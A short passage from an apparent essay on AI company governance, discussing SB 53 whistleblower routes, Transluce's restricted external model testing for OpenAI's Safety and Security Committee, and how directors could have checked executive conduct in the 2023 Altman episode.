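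SB 53 helps somewhat because a report about a chief executive can bypass that person and go to other directors. An employee can also go straight to the attorney general, which still works if the directors are too loyal to the chief executive to listen.

OpenAI restricts what Transluce can publish, but the company's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. Directors could therefore learn about a problem in an internal model even though Transluce cannot publish it. However, OpenAI decides what Transluce may examine, and the six-week project covers tests of models, not executives' conduct.

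The committee also needs its own lawyer and the right to question anyone in the company. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023, but they had no established way to check Sutskever's memo without alerting Altman. If they had regularly reviewed signed clearances, their lawyer could have asked the general counsel about GPT-4 Turbo without revealing that Altman's job was at stake.
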